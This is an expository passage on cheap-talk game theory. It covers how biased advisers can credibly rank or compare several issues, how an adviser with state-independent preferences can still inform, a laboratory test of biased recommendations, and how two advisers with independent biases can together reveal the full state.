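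Both parties need supermodular payoffs. Suppose an official wants the largest grants to go to the projects that need them least, because he can divert what is left over. The swap inequality is then reversed, and he would turn the ranking upside down. (An adviser who is indifferent to the facts satisfies the inequality with equality, so he has no reason to lie.)

### How much a ranking reveals

If N independent states are uniform on [0, 1], the jth lowest has an expected value of j/(N + 1), as Chakraborty and Harbaugh note in their slides. With three issues, for example, the decision maker chooses 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The variance of the jth lowest state is j(N + 1 − j)/((N + 1)²(N + 2)). Averaging this over all N positions gives a residual variance per issue of

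1/(6(N + 1)).

If the issues' values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the average variance left per issue after the adviser ranks them is 1/12 with one issue, the same as under babbling. Ranking two issues reduces it to 1/18, or about 0.056, and ranking five reduces it to 1/36, or about 0.028.

The adviser could instead discuss each issue separately, using the intervals of the one-issue model. Those intervals become coarser as the bias grows, but the ranking does not change. The table shows how many issues the adviser must rank before the complete ranking leaves less uncertainty than the best separate conversations.

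| Bias on each issue | Residual variance with separate conversations | Issues needed for a ranking to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 0.083 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 0.061 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 0.031 | 5 |
| 1/20 | 0.016 | 10 |

At a bias of 1/10, the adviser can credibly say whether each state is below 0.3, which is more useful than knowing which of two states is larger. At a bias above 1/4, the adviser can reveal nothing by discussing each issue separately, but ranking even two issues removes a third of the uncertainty. As in the one-issue model, the adviser also prefers whichever method leaves less uncertainty. Even more informative equilibria may exist, since Chakraborty and Harbaugh do not try to find them all.

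### Many issues

When there are many issues, an issue's rank almost determines its level. If a professor ranks 100 students whose abilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the student who is 30th from the bottom has an expected ability of 0.297, with a standard deviation of only 0.045. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's Theorem 2 is a general version of this result. If the states are independent and have the same distribution, then as the number of issues grows, a complete ranking makes both parties' average payoffs per issue converge to what they would be if the decision maker knew every state.

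The proof uses the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, by which the distribution of values in a large random sample approaches the distribution they were drawn from. The decision maker already knows that distribution, so if an issue ranks 30% of the way up a long list, she can infer that its state is close to the distribution's 30th percentile.

This inference requires the stocks' values to be independent, or nearly so. Suppose the value of each stock is c + εₖ, where c is the state of the whole market and the εₖ are independent and specific to each stock. Since c is the same for every stock, it doesn't affect their order. A complete ranking of enough stocks therefore reveals almost everything about the εₖ but nothing about c. If c accounts for half the variance of each stock's value, at least half the uncertainty remains however many stocks the analyst ranks. The ranking is still useful to an investor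 choosing between stocks, but not to one deciding whether to buy stocks at all.

Rankings are also useful outside cheap talk. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) finds that when a principal delegates several decisions without knowing the agent's preferences, a rule based on rankings can give the principal the best worst-case outcome.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The decision maker always does at least as well with the complete ranking, because she can ignore detail she does not need. The adviser may prefer a partial one. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, the adviser is a professor and the decision maker is an employer who hires a student only if his expected ability is above 3/5. Abilities are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The professor's payoff is the total ability of the students hired, so he wants every student hired.

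A single student has an expected ability of 1/2 and gets no job, and nothing the professor says can change that. If there are two students, the professor can truthfully rank them, and the better one gets a job with an expected ability of 2/3. With three students, a complete ranking gives estimates of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so only the best gets a job. But if the professor names the top two without ordering them, the estimate for each is 5/8, and both get jobs. The employer's total expected gain over her threshold is then 0.05, compared with 0.15 under the complete ranking.

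With a very large class, the professor can place the top 80% in this way, because their average ability is just above 3/5. With a complete ranking, the professor could place only 40%. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this could explain why some elite schools inflate grades or withhold them from employers.

These rankings assume that the employer initially expects the same of every student. If she expects more of one than another, she learns more from a high rank for the one she thought was weaker. When her threshold is high, the professor may be tempted to put that student first so that at least someone gets a job.

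Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study a similar temptation in *Pandering to Persuade*. Their adviser recommends one of several projects to a decision maker who can also reject them all. He shares her preferences, except that he ignores the value to her of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, he favors "conditionally better-looking" projects, which look better once he has recommended them, even if both parties would gain more from another project. Such a project can have a lower expected value before the recommendation. For example, a project that is certain to be worth 0.6 has a higher expected value than one whose value is uniform on [0, 1]. But an honest adviser would recommend the uncertain project only if it were worth more than 0.6, so his recommendation raises its expected value to 0.8.

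If the employer interviews the students herself, the professor may rank a weak student above a strong one who is likely to do well in the interview anyway. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that the complete ranking may not be credible in this case, but that some division into two groups still is if there are enough issues.

### When the adviser has a favorite

The mayor's head of public works has a bias of 0.3 on roads and 0.1 on parks. If the mayor took his ranking at face value, she would choose 2/3 for whichever he ranked first and 1/3 for the other. Suppose roads need 0.5 and parks need 0.6. His loss is 0.22 if he truthfully ranks parks first, but only 0.15 if he ranks roads first. He would rank parks first only when they needed at least 0.2 more than roads.

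The mayor can allow for this. Because he is reluctant to put parks first, she takes the word "parks" as strong evidence and "roads" as weak evidence. Her new response changes his incentives again, so the cut moves beyond 0.2. Chakraborty and Harbaugh work out where it settles when the two issues are independent and uniform and the adviser weights them equally. If he says "parks" whenever θ₂ exceeds θ₁ by more than κ, the equilibrium condition is

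κ(1 + 3κ − κ²) / (3(1 + 2κ − κ²)) = b₁ − b₂.

For the mayor's adviser, b₁ − b₂ = 0.2 and κ = 0.47. He says "parks" in 14% of states, and the mayor then chooses 0.18 for roads and 0.82 for parks. Otherwise she chooses 0.55 for roads and 0.45 for parks. Her total residual variance is 0.133, compared with 0.167 under babbling. Separate conversations are better in this case, reducing it to 0.114.

The equation depends only on the difference between the two biases. An adviser with biases of 1.3 and 1.1 would therefore make the same comparison, although he would reveal nothing if consulted on each issue separately.

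This equation has a solution only if the biases differ by less than 1/2. For larger differences, the line that separates the two messages must also change its slope. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an example with biases of 1 on the first issue and 1/4 on the second. The adviser says whether θ₂ is above or below 0.16 + 0.11θ₁, and the decision maker chooses (0.49, 0.61) if it is above and (0.54, 0.11) if it is below. The adviser wants a higher action on the first issue so much that an increase of 0.05 there can make up for a decrease of 0.50 on the second.

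The message is mostly about the second issue and halves the residual variance on it, from 0.083 to 0.042. If the second issue were the only one, the adviser would just babble, but including an issue on which he is even more biased makes him credible.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove in Theorem 3 that an adviser can usually still rank two issues credibly when the game is slightly asymmetric, whether in biases, weights or distributions. An equilibrium with two messages consists of four actions, one per issue after each message, which must satisfy four equations. In a symmetric game, the honest ranking solves these equations. Unless the equations are degenerate at that solution, a small change in the game moves the solution only slightly. Degenerate games are exceptional, and an arbitrarily small change in the adviser's payoffs removes the degeneracy. Because the new equilibrium is close to the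 old one, the adviser still sends each message about half the time.

The adviser can adjust his ranking for his own bias, for example by saying whether 2θ₁ exceeds θ₂, or he can give an unadjusted ranking and let the decision maker discount it. If his favorites belong to a known group, such as students in his own field, he can rank the issues within each group without adjustment.

### How unequal the adviser's weights can be

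Suppose the adviser has the same bias b on both issues but cares less about errors on the second. Let r be the weight the adviser puts on errors on the second issue divided by the weight on the first. When the two issues' values are independent and uniformly distributed, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that the adviser can credibly rank the issues and influence the decision maker if r is above 1/3 when b = 1/2, and if r is above 3/5 when b = 1.

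The following calculation reproduces both limits. The adviser is most willing to admit that the first issue is low and the second is high when the state is (0, 1). If he makes this admission only in states very close to that corner, the decision maker responds with an action close to (0, 1), and otherwise she chooses an action close to (1/2, 1/2). With the larger weight set to 1, the admission changes his loss in two ways:

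- On the first issue, his loss rises by b² − (b − 1/2)² = b − 1/4.
- On the second issue, his loss falls by r((b + 1/2)² − b²) = r(b + 1/4).

He is willing to make the admission only if the gain exceeds the cost, which requires

r > (4b − 1)/(4b + 1).

At b = 5, the smaller weight must be at least 91% of the larger, and at b = 50 it must be at least 99%.

With some other preferences, the adviser can credibly compare two issues however unequal his weights on them are. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that this holds when his payoff on each issue is a weight times v(θ)w(a), where v and w are increasing and v(0) = 0. But when the weights are very unequal, he makes nearly the same statement in every state, so it reveals little.

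### The order of the quantifiers

Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that Theorem 3 differs in "the order of quantifiers" from the limit on communication that Levy and Razin prove for large biases, so the two results need not conflict.

For a typical symmetric game with a bias of fixed size, Theorem 3 shows that an influential comparison still exists after small enough asymmetries are introduced. Levy and Razin instead fix the asymmetry, including the ratio between the biases, and increase the size of the biases until at most k actions account for nearly all states.

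Both results can be true because the tolerance for asymmetry shrinks as the bias grows. In the example with unequal weights, the comparison remains credible if 1 − r is less than 2/(4b + 1). Some gap between the weights is small enough for any given bias, but a fixed gap becomes too large once b reaches (1 + r)/(4(1 − r)). If the smaller weight is 90% of the larger, this happens at b = 4.75.

Here, b = 4.75 means that the distance between the adviser's and the decision maker's ideal actions is almost five times the whole range of the state. With a bias of 1, already as large as that range, the smaller weight could be as low as 60% of the larger. So Theorem 3 is the better guide for biases of ordinary size in this example. The tolerance could be smaller with other distributions.

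The kind of asymmetry also matters. When the issues are uniform and the weights are equal, biases in a fixed 4-to-3 ratio still allow a useful comparison however large they are, as in the previous section. With equal biases and unequal weights, k = 1 and the comparison eventually disappears as the biases grow. Chakraborty and Harbaugh accept this limit in their later paper *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, citing Levy and Razin's result as showing that sufficient symmetry "can be necessary".

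### Finding two issues that are similar enough

An adviser who treats every issue differently may still treat two of them almost alike. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show in Theorem 4 that such a pair must exist when there are enough independent issues. The result requires the payoffs and distributions to come from a compact set, which roughly means that they cannot become more and more extreme as the number of issues grows. The set must also exclude the degenerate cases that Theorem 3 leaves out.

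By Theorem 3, every possible kind of issue has a neighborhood of similar kinds, and the adviser can compare any two kinds within it. A finite number of these neighborhoods covers all possible kinds. If there are more issues than neighborhoods, at least two issues belong to the same one. Because the issues are independent, comparing these two reveals nothing about the others, so adding more issues cannot undo the equilibrium.

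Suppose the adviser has a bias of 1 on every issue, and his weights lie between 0.1 and 1. He can credibly compare two issues if the smaller weight is more than 60% of the larger. To rule out every such comparison, each weight would have to be at most 60% of the next larger one. With six issues, the smallest weight could then be at most 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, which is below the minimum of 0.1. Six issues therefore guarantee that he can credibly compare at least one pair. With a bias of 10, the 60% threshold rises to 39/41, or about 95%, and the same calculation shows that the guarantee requires 48 issues.

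This guarantee is much weaker than Theorem 2's. It ensures that some issues are comparable, and that the number of comparable pairs grows with the number of issues, but much of what the adviser knows may stay hidden. It also fails if the weights can become arbitrarily small. If the bias is 1 and each weight is half the one before it, no two issues are similar enough to compare, however many there are.

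## Can an adviser who always wants the same thing still inform?

An adviser with a large bias can lose the ability to compare two issues credibly if his weights on them differ even slightly. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that this problem disappears if his preferences are state-independent, meaning that what he wants does not depend on the facts. In their model, the decision maker's action on each issue is her best estimate of its state, and the adviser's payoff is a continuous function U(a) of her actions, which she knows. If there are at least two issues and every state in some region is possible, then for any such U and any distribution of the states there is an influential equilibrium, one in which his advice affects her actions.

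Suppose a seller has two products whose qualities, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The buyer buys amounts a₁ and a₂, equal to her estimates of the two qualities. The seller earns $2 per unit on product 1 and $1 per unit on product 2, so his payoff is U = 2a₁ + a₂. If he reveals nothing, both her estimates are 1/2 and he earns $1.50.

An honest ranking is not credible here. If the buyer believed it, the seller would earn $1.67 by naming product 1 and $1.33 by naming product 2, so he would always name product 1.

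### Turning the line

The honest ranking divides the square of possible states along its diagonal. The seller can instead divide it along a different line through the center, saying "product 2" when θ₂ − 1/2 exceeds t(θ₁ − 1/2) and "product 1" otherwise. The slope t determines what the buyer infers from each message.

| Slope t | Estimates after "product 2" | Seller earns | Estimates after "product 1" | Seller earns |
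|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.67) | $1.33 | (0.67, 0.33) | $1.67 |
| 0.646 | (0.39, 0.72) | $1.50 | (0.61, 0.28) | $1.50 |
| 0 | (0.50, 0.75) | $1.75 | (0.50, 0.25) | $1.25 |

When the slope t is 1, the adviser prefers to say "product 1", and when it is 0, he prefers to say "product 2". The two messages are worth the same to him when t/3 + t²/12 = 1/4, which gives t = √7 − 2, or about 0.646. At that slope, he has no reason to lie in any state.

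Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof for two issues uses the same idea:

1. Draw a line through any point inside the set of possible states, and let the adviser say which side the state is on. The decision maker's estimate after each message is the average state on that side. Each average lies inside its own side, so the two estimates differ.
2. Let D be the adviser's payoff after the first message minus his payoff after the second. As the line turns, the averages move continuously, and so does D.
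3. After half a turn, the line is back where it started, but the two sides have swapped messages. D therefore has the same size as before and the opposite sign.
4. D must have been zero at some angle in between. At that angle, the adviser is equally well off after either message.

With three or more issues, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. This leaves enough freedom to make the two messages equally likely as well.

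With a single issue, the line becomes a point, which can be moved but not rotated. Communication is then possible only if moving the point changes which message the adviser prefers. That never happens if he always wants a higher action, but it can if he likes movement in either direction. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the example of a broker who earns a fee φ on each unit that an investor trades. Suppose the investor holds 0.5 units and her ideal holding is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. If the broker tells her whether her ideal holding is above or below 0.5, she trades 0.25 − φ units in that direction, provided that the fee is below 0.25. He earns the same amount either way, so she can believe him.

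### What the buyer learns

The buyer in the two-product example learns more about product 2, on which the seller earns less. If the seller earned w times as much on product 1 as on product 2, the slope would be √(w² + 3) − w. At w = 100, the slope is 0.015, so the seller reveals little more than whether product 2 is above average. The message moves the buyer's estimate of product 2 by 0.25 and her estimate of product 1 by only 0.0025.

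Her total residual variance is 0.111 with equal commissions, 0.109 at w = 2 and 0.104 at w = 100, compared with 0.167 under babbling. In this example, therefore, favoritism doesn't reduce the total amount she learns. But if she mostly needs to know about product 1, a message almost entirely about product 2 is not much use to her.

The adviser may also want one estimate to be high and the other low. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a political campaign with payoff U = 4a₁ − a₂, where a₁ is the public's estimate of the campaign's own candidate and a₂ is its estimate of the rival. If the two candidates' qualities are independent and uniform, the equilibrium estimates (a₁, a₂) are about (0.56, 0.74) after one message and (0.44, 0.26) after the other. The campaign can raise its own candidate's standing only by raising the rival's, and attacking the rival lowers both.

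The line can pass through any interior point, so there are many equilibria. The seller with the double commission could instead say whether product 2 is at least half as good as product 1. He would say yes in three quarters of states, and the buyer's estimates would then be (0.44, 0.61). If he said no, they would be (0.67, 0.17). Each pair is again worth $1.50 to him, but the buyer's residual variance is higher, at 0.120.

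For some payoffs, the adviser can give much more detail. If U is linear, as it is for this seller, he can divide each side of the line again with a new line through the average state on that side. He turns the new line until its two messages are equally good for him. The buyer's estimates after these two messages average to the old estimate, which was worth $1.50 to the seller, so each new estimate is also worth $1.50. By repeating this, he can divide the buyer's estimates more and more finely along the line 2a₁ + a₂ = 1.5, which is at right angles to (2, 1). Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that with N issues, he can reveal almost everything on N − 1 dimensions.

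An adviser with a shifted ideal point can report exactly along such a direction only for special distributions, but one with state-independent preferences will follow any division that keeps his payoff constant. (He also has no positive reason to tell the truth. According to Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*, Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) found that no influential equilibrium of this model is robust to uncertainty about the adviser's preferences, although Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication can survive some limited kinds.)

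### When talking pays

The seller in the two-product example earns $1.50 whether or not he informs the buyer, but in general, whether an adviser gains from communication depends on the shape of U. U is quasiconvex if a weighted average of two actions is never better for him than the better of the two. In equilibrium, every message gives him the same payoff, and the decision maker's estimate without advice is a weighted average of her estimates after the messages. If U is quasiconvex, he therefore does at least as well by communicating, whatever the state. If U is quasiconcave, communication can hurt him but never help him.

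A seller who wants to sell one product but does not care which has quasiconvex preferences. Suppose the buyer will take at most one of two products and has an outside option whose value, known only to her, is uniform on [0, 1]. Without advice, she expects each product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller names the better one, she expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722.

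Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller like this with any number of products, whose values are independent and identically distributed. They prove that he can do no better through cheap talk than to name the best product. Committing to a disclosure policy would help him only if he gained on average from telling the buyer more about that product. He would not gain if her outside option were uniformly distributed, because the probability of a sale would then be proportional to her estimate of the product's value.

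The extra information in these equilibria never hurts a single decision maker, but it can hurt when there are several, because each is also affected by how the others respond. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example is a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Some jurors care about whether the defendant is technically guilty, and others about whether he deserves punishment. The defense attorney knows the strength of the case on each point, θ₁ and θ₂. A juror in group i votes to convict if the estimate aᵢ of θᵢ exceeds a private threshold τᵢ, and gets θᵢ − τᵢ from a conviction and zero from an acquittal.

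If all four quantities are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the probability of conviction is a₁a₂, which is 1/4 without communication. If the attorney says which part of the case is weaker, the estimates become 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of conviction falls to 2/9. This information would raise the expected payoff of a juror who decided alone from 0.125 to 0.139. Under unanimity, it lowers each juror's expected payoff from 0.063 to 0.056, because one group becomes more likely to block a conviction that the other wants.

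Communicating with several people can also hurt the adviser. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's auction example, a seller tells bidders which of two attributes of an object is stronger. This helps the object reach someone who values that attribute, but it weakens competition by spreading the bidders' valuations apart. With uniform attributes and tastes, the expected price is 0.50 without communication. If the seller names the stronger attribute, the expected price is 0.44 with two bidders, 0.50 with three and 0.53 with four.

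### The best payoff an adviser can secure

Lipnowski and Ravid find the highest payoff that an adviser with state-independent preferences can get from cheap talk, even when the action need not be an estimate. They say he can secure a payoff s if some way of releasing information, honest or not, gives him at least s from every message. He can get a payoff above his babbling payoff in equilibrium exactly when he can secure it.

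In one example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can keep the status quo, pass reform 1 or pass reform 2. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the think tank. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure it is the good one. At exactly 3/4, she is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo.

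If the think tank always revealed the good reform, its lowest payoff would be 1, from the message "reform 1", so it can secure a payoff of 1. It cannot secure more, because at least one message must leave reform 2 looking no more likely than it did at the start. But full revelation is not an equilibrium, since the think tank would say "reform 2" whichever reform was good.

The think tank can still get a payoff of 1 by making its favorite message less informative. It says "reform 2" whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. After hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker is exactly 3/4 sure that reform 2 is good, and she passes it half the time. Both messages are then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to depart from these probabilities.

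If the think tank could commit to the same probabilities, the lawmaker could pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommended it, and the think tank's expected payoff would be 5/3. On a graph of the think tank's payoff against the lawmaker's belief, commitment lets the think tank join any two points with a straight line, but under cheap talk the line must be horizontal because every message must give the think tank the same payoff. The highest payoffs it can reach with horizontal lines form the quasiconcave envelope of its original payoff curve. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that this envelope gives the adviser's best cheap talk payoff in general. They also show that, with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior belief the adviser either gets his favorite outcome through cheap talk or would strictly gain from commitment.

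### A yes-or-no decision and one check

The rotating line shows that an adviser can change what the decision maker believes about several issues. *Supplement to “Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives”* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) extends the argument to her estimate of any multidimensional statistic of the state. But changing her beliefs or estimates need not change what she does.

A yes-or-no decision is the extreme case. If the adviser always wants a yes, every message he sends must lead to a yes with the same probability, however many things he knows. He could tell a shopper which feature of a phone is best, but she would be no more likely to buy the phone.

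Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, show that communication can matter again if the buyer can check one attribute before she decides. The product has N attributes, each good or bad, and the buyer initially regards them all as alike. In what they call a top-k equilibrium, the seller names the k best attributes without ranking them, breaking ties at random. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys only if it is good. The seller is truthful because he wants her to check where she is most likely to find a good attribute.

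Their numerical example has four attributes. The product's value equals the number of good attributes, and every number from 0 to 4 is equally likely. The price ranges and probabilities below follow from their formulas.

| Attributes named | Prices at which the equilibrium exists | Probability of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.67 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 2.00 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 to 2.33 | 0.6 |

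Without communication, the buyer always buys at prices below 1. Between 1 and 3, she checks an attribute at random and buys with probability 0.5. The seller gains from talking only if the price is above 1 and no higher than 2.33. Above 2.33, she would rather check an attribute that he did not name, because finding that one of the worst attributes is good is stronger evidence of a good product.

At a price of 1.5, the buyer's expected gain is 0.75 if she checks at random and 0.80 if the seller names the best attribute. At 1.67, the highest price at which naming one attribute works, she gains nothing from his advice.

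Ball and Gao show that if the seller can set the price before he learns the state, he should choose the highest price that supports one of the top-k equilibria or the outcome without communication. In this example, he does best to charge 3 and reveal nothing, which earns an expected revenue of 1.5. Naming two or three attributes would earn him at most 1.4.

### A laboratory test

In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2019) tested a recommendation game with undergraduates at Indiana University. A "consultant" knew which of two projects, A or B, was good, and recommended one to a "client". The client could choose either project or take an alternative whose value, known only to her, was drawn uniformly between $0 and $10. In most treatments, the good project was worth $10 to her and the bad one was worth nothing. The consultant earned nothing if the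 client took the alternative.

There were four sessions of 20 students, with ten in each role. Each session went through four treatments of ten rounds, and in each treatment every client met every consultant once. In the first treatment, the consultant earned $8 whichever project the client chose. In the second, he earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In the third, the client did not know which of these two pay schemes he had. In the fourth, he earned $8 for either project, but B was worth only $5 to the client when it was good. (The computer picked one round from each treatment for payment.)

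The table shows behavior in the last five rounds of each treatment.

| Treatment | Recommended A when B was good | Recommended B when A was good | Clients who accepted A | Clients who accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher pay for A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Pay unknown to client: consultants with higher pay for A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Pay unknown to client: consultants with equal pay | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
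| Equal pay, B worth less | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When both projects paid the consultant equally, clients accepted 79% of recommendations. Without advice, a client maximizing her expected earnings would have chosen one of the projects only half the time. When A paid the consultant more, consultants pushed it and clients discounted those recommendations. When clients did not know the pay scheme, even consultants who were paid equally for both projects often lied by recommending B to avoid looking biased. Clients did not seem to allow fully for this. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B, when the best response to the actual lying was to accept 66%.

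These results support the general predictions about lying and discounting, but they do not test the rotating-line theorem, which applies only to states that vary in at least two dimensions. The state in the experiment had only two possible values. Without any aversion to lying, consultants in the second treatment would always have recommended A, and clients would have learned nothing. Clients learned something because many consultants were reluctant to lie. Of the 40 consultants, only seven lied at least 80% of the time when they had a financial reason to, and eight lied less than 20% of the time.

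The sample was also small, with only four sessions. Chung and Harbaugh treated each session as one observation because the students learned from one another, so their rank test could not give a p-value below 1/16. The predicted differences in lying appeared in all four sessions, but the treatments always came in the same order, so learning may explain part of the differences.

Clients earned about $27.42 on average across the four treatments. They would have earned $30.06 by responding optimally to the consultants' actual behavior. A client who ignored all recommendations and took a project only when her alternative was worth less than $5 could have expected $25.

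## How can two biased advisers together reveal everything?

A single biased adviser almost always withholds some information. A second adviser who knows the same facts can supply what is missing. The decision maker can ask both advisers the same question and compare their answers, or she can ask each about a different quantity. When there is only one issue, she can only compare answers, and this method is fragile.

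### Comparing two reports on one issue

Suppose θ is a number between 0 and 1. Advisers A and B both observe it exactly, and neither hears the other's report. A wants an action 0.1 higher than the decision maker does, and B wants one 0.2 higher. She believes the lower of their reports and acts on it. If B tells the truth, A can't raise the action by exaggerating, because B's report is then the lower one. He can only lower it, which he doesn't want. The same is true of B, so both tell the truth and she learns θ.

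This rule fails if the advisers lean in opposite directions, because the one who wants a lower action would understate θ. When their reports conflict, the decision maker can't tell who lied, so her response must deter both. Suppose A wants an action 0.2 higher than she does and B wants one 0.2 lower, and A reports 0.6 while B reports 0.5. If the truth is 0.5, A lied, and he gains from any action between 0.5 and 0.9. If the truth is 0.6, B lied, and he gains from any action between 0.2 and 0.6. To deter both, she must choose an action of at most 0.2 or at least 0.9.

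With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, there may be no such action. If A reports 0.55 and B reports 0.45, A gains from anything between 0.45 and 1.05, and B from anything between −0.05 and 0.55. Together these ranges cover the whole scale. Battaglini proves that when the biases are opposed, full revelation is possible exactly when their sizes add up to at most half the length of the scale.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) studied a legislature that hears from two committees with biases b and −b. They found an equilibrium that reveals much, but not all, of the committees' information. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the same game also has a fully revealing equilibrium when the legislature is free to choose any policy. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give the legislature's expected losses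 in both equilibria when the state is uniformly distributed. The table compares these losses with the legislature's loss when it hears from only one committee.

| Size of each bias | One committee | Two committees (Gilligan and Krehbiel) | Two committees (Krishna and Morgan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

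The third column is 16b³/3, the legislature's loss if it learned every state exactly except those inside one interval of length 4b. At b = 1/4, that interval is the whole scale. The last column is zero until b exceeds 1/4, which agrees with Battaglini's condition.

### Why these equilibria are hard to believe

In the example with reports of 0.6 and 0.5, the decision maker has to choose 0.2 or less, or 0.9 or more. This choice makes sense only if she believes that the state is far from both reports. That is a strange belief to hold when two experts nearly agree, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule. Truthful advisers never contradict each other, so conflicting reports have zero probability, and the rule doesn't restrict what she believes after a zero-probability event.

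Battaglini tests these equilibria by supposing that each adviser has a small chance of unknowingly observing a random number instead of the state. Conflicting reports then occur, and the decision maker interprets them using Bayes' rule. If the random number has the same distribution as the state, the two reports are equally likely to be wrong, so her best estimate is close to their average. An adviser who wants 0.2 more can therefore get almost exactly that by overstating θ by 0.4.

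In a 1999 draft, Battaglini proves that with one issue, no truthful equilibrium passes this test, however long the scale is. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind passes it.

### Asking each adviser a different question

Now suppose there are two issues and the state can be any point in the plane. A's bias is (2, 1) and B's is (1, −1). Their directions of agreement with the decision maker are (1, −2) and (1, 1), and every state is a combination of these two directions. For example,

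(3, 0) = 1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (1, 1).

In Battaglini's construction, A reports the first coefficient, which is 1 here, and B reports the second, which is 2. The decision maker combines the two reports and chooses (3, 0).

A's ideal action in this state is (5, 1). If B truthfully reports 2, A can induce the following actions:

| A's report | Action | A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 10 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1) | 6.25 |
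| 1 (the truth) | (3, 0) | 5 |
| 1.5 | (3.5, −1) | 6.25 |
| 2 | (4, −2) | 10 |

By overstating his coefficient, A gets more of what he wants on the first issue, but he loses more than he gains on the second. If his report is wrong by δ, the action moves by δ × (1, −2), and his loss is

(δ − 2)² + (−2δ − 1)² = 5 + 5δ².

He can't avoid the loss of 5, and any lie adds 5δ² to it. B's loss is 2 + 2δ² by the same calculation, so he also tells the truth.

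A and the decision maker disagree about 2a₁ + a₂, which A would like to be higher by 5. A's report moves the decision only along (1, −2), and a step in that direction changes this quantity by 2 − 2 = 0, so only B's report affects it. This removes the spillovers that would give a lone adviser a reason to lie, however the issues are correlated or distributed.

The two coefficients are (θ₁ − θ₂)/3 for A and (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 for B. Each adviser therefore reports the quantity on which the other is biased. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives an example in which a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. If there were no limits on what she could spend on each, then under this construction she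 would base education spending on the right-wing analyst's report and military spending on the left-wing analyst's.

### The general condition

Let bᴬ and bᴮ be the two bias vectors. The construction requires them to be linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. The proof for two issues has four steps:

1. Choose a direction dᴬ at right angles to bᴬ and a direction dᴮ at right angles to bᴮ. Because the biases are linearly independent, these directions are too, so every state can be written in exactly one way as θ = cᴬdᴬ + cᴮdᴮ.
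2. A reports a number rᴬ and B reports rᴮ. The decision maker chooses rᴬdᴬ + rᴮdᴮ.
3. If B reports cᴮ, the action is θ + (rᴬ − cᴬ)dᴬ. A's loss is then |(rᴬ − cᴬ)dᴬ − bᴬ|², which equals (rᴬ − cᴬ)²|dᴬ|² + |bᴬ|² because dᴬ and bᴬ are at right angles. It is lowest when rᴬ = cᴬ.
4. The same argument applies to B. Both reports are therefore true, and the decision maker's response gives her her ideal action.

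Any pair of numbers describes exactly one state, so the advisers cannot contradict each other. The decision maker never has to form a belief about an event that should not have happened, and if one adviser makes a small mistake, her action changes only slightly. (The 1999 draft claims that the same strategies remain an equilibrium when advisers sometimes observe the wrong state. This is a little too strong, since she should then adjust her response to allow for errors, but for any given pair of reports the adjustment vanishes as errors become rare.)

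This works only if the mayor can choose whatever action the two reports imply. Her two advisers, with biases of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.3), meet the condition on biases, but some pairs of reports would imply spending outside her budget limits.

If the biases are parallel, both advisers agree with the decision maker along the same direction, and neither can be trusted about any other direction. The decision maker may still be able to learn everything by comparing their reports. Ambrus and Takahashi show that this is always possible when the biases point the same way, and also when the state space is unbounded. But these equilibria again need a special response to contradictory reports, which is unnecessary when the biases are linearly independent.

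Battaglini says in the published article that full revelation is "generically possible", meaning it fails only in exceptional cases. Any angle between the biases is enough in theory, but a very small one makes the reports hard to use in practice. If B's bias were (2.02, 1) instead of (1, −1), the coefficients for the state (3, 0) would be 303 and −300. An error of 0.01 in A's observation of the state could move the action by as much as 2.5, compared with about 0.01 under the original biases.

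### Larger conflicts and unequal weights

The construction uses only the directions of the biases, not their lengths. If A's bias were (200, 100), his loss would be 50,000 + 5δ². He would be much unhappier with the outcome, but a lie would add the same amount to his loss as before, so he would make the same report.

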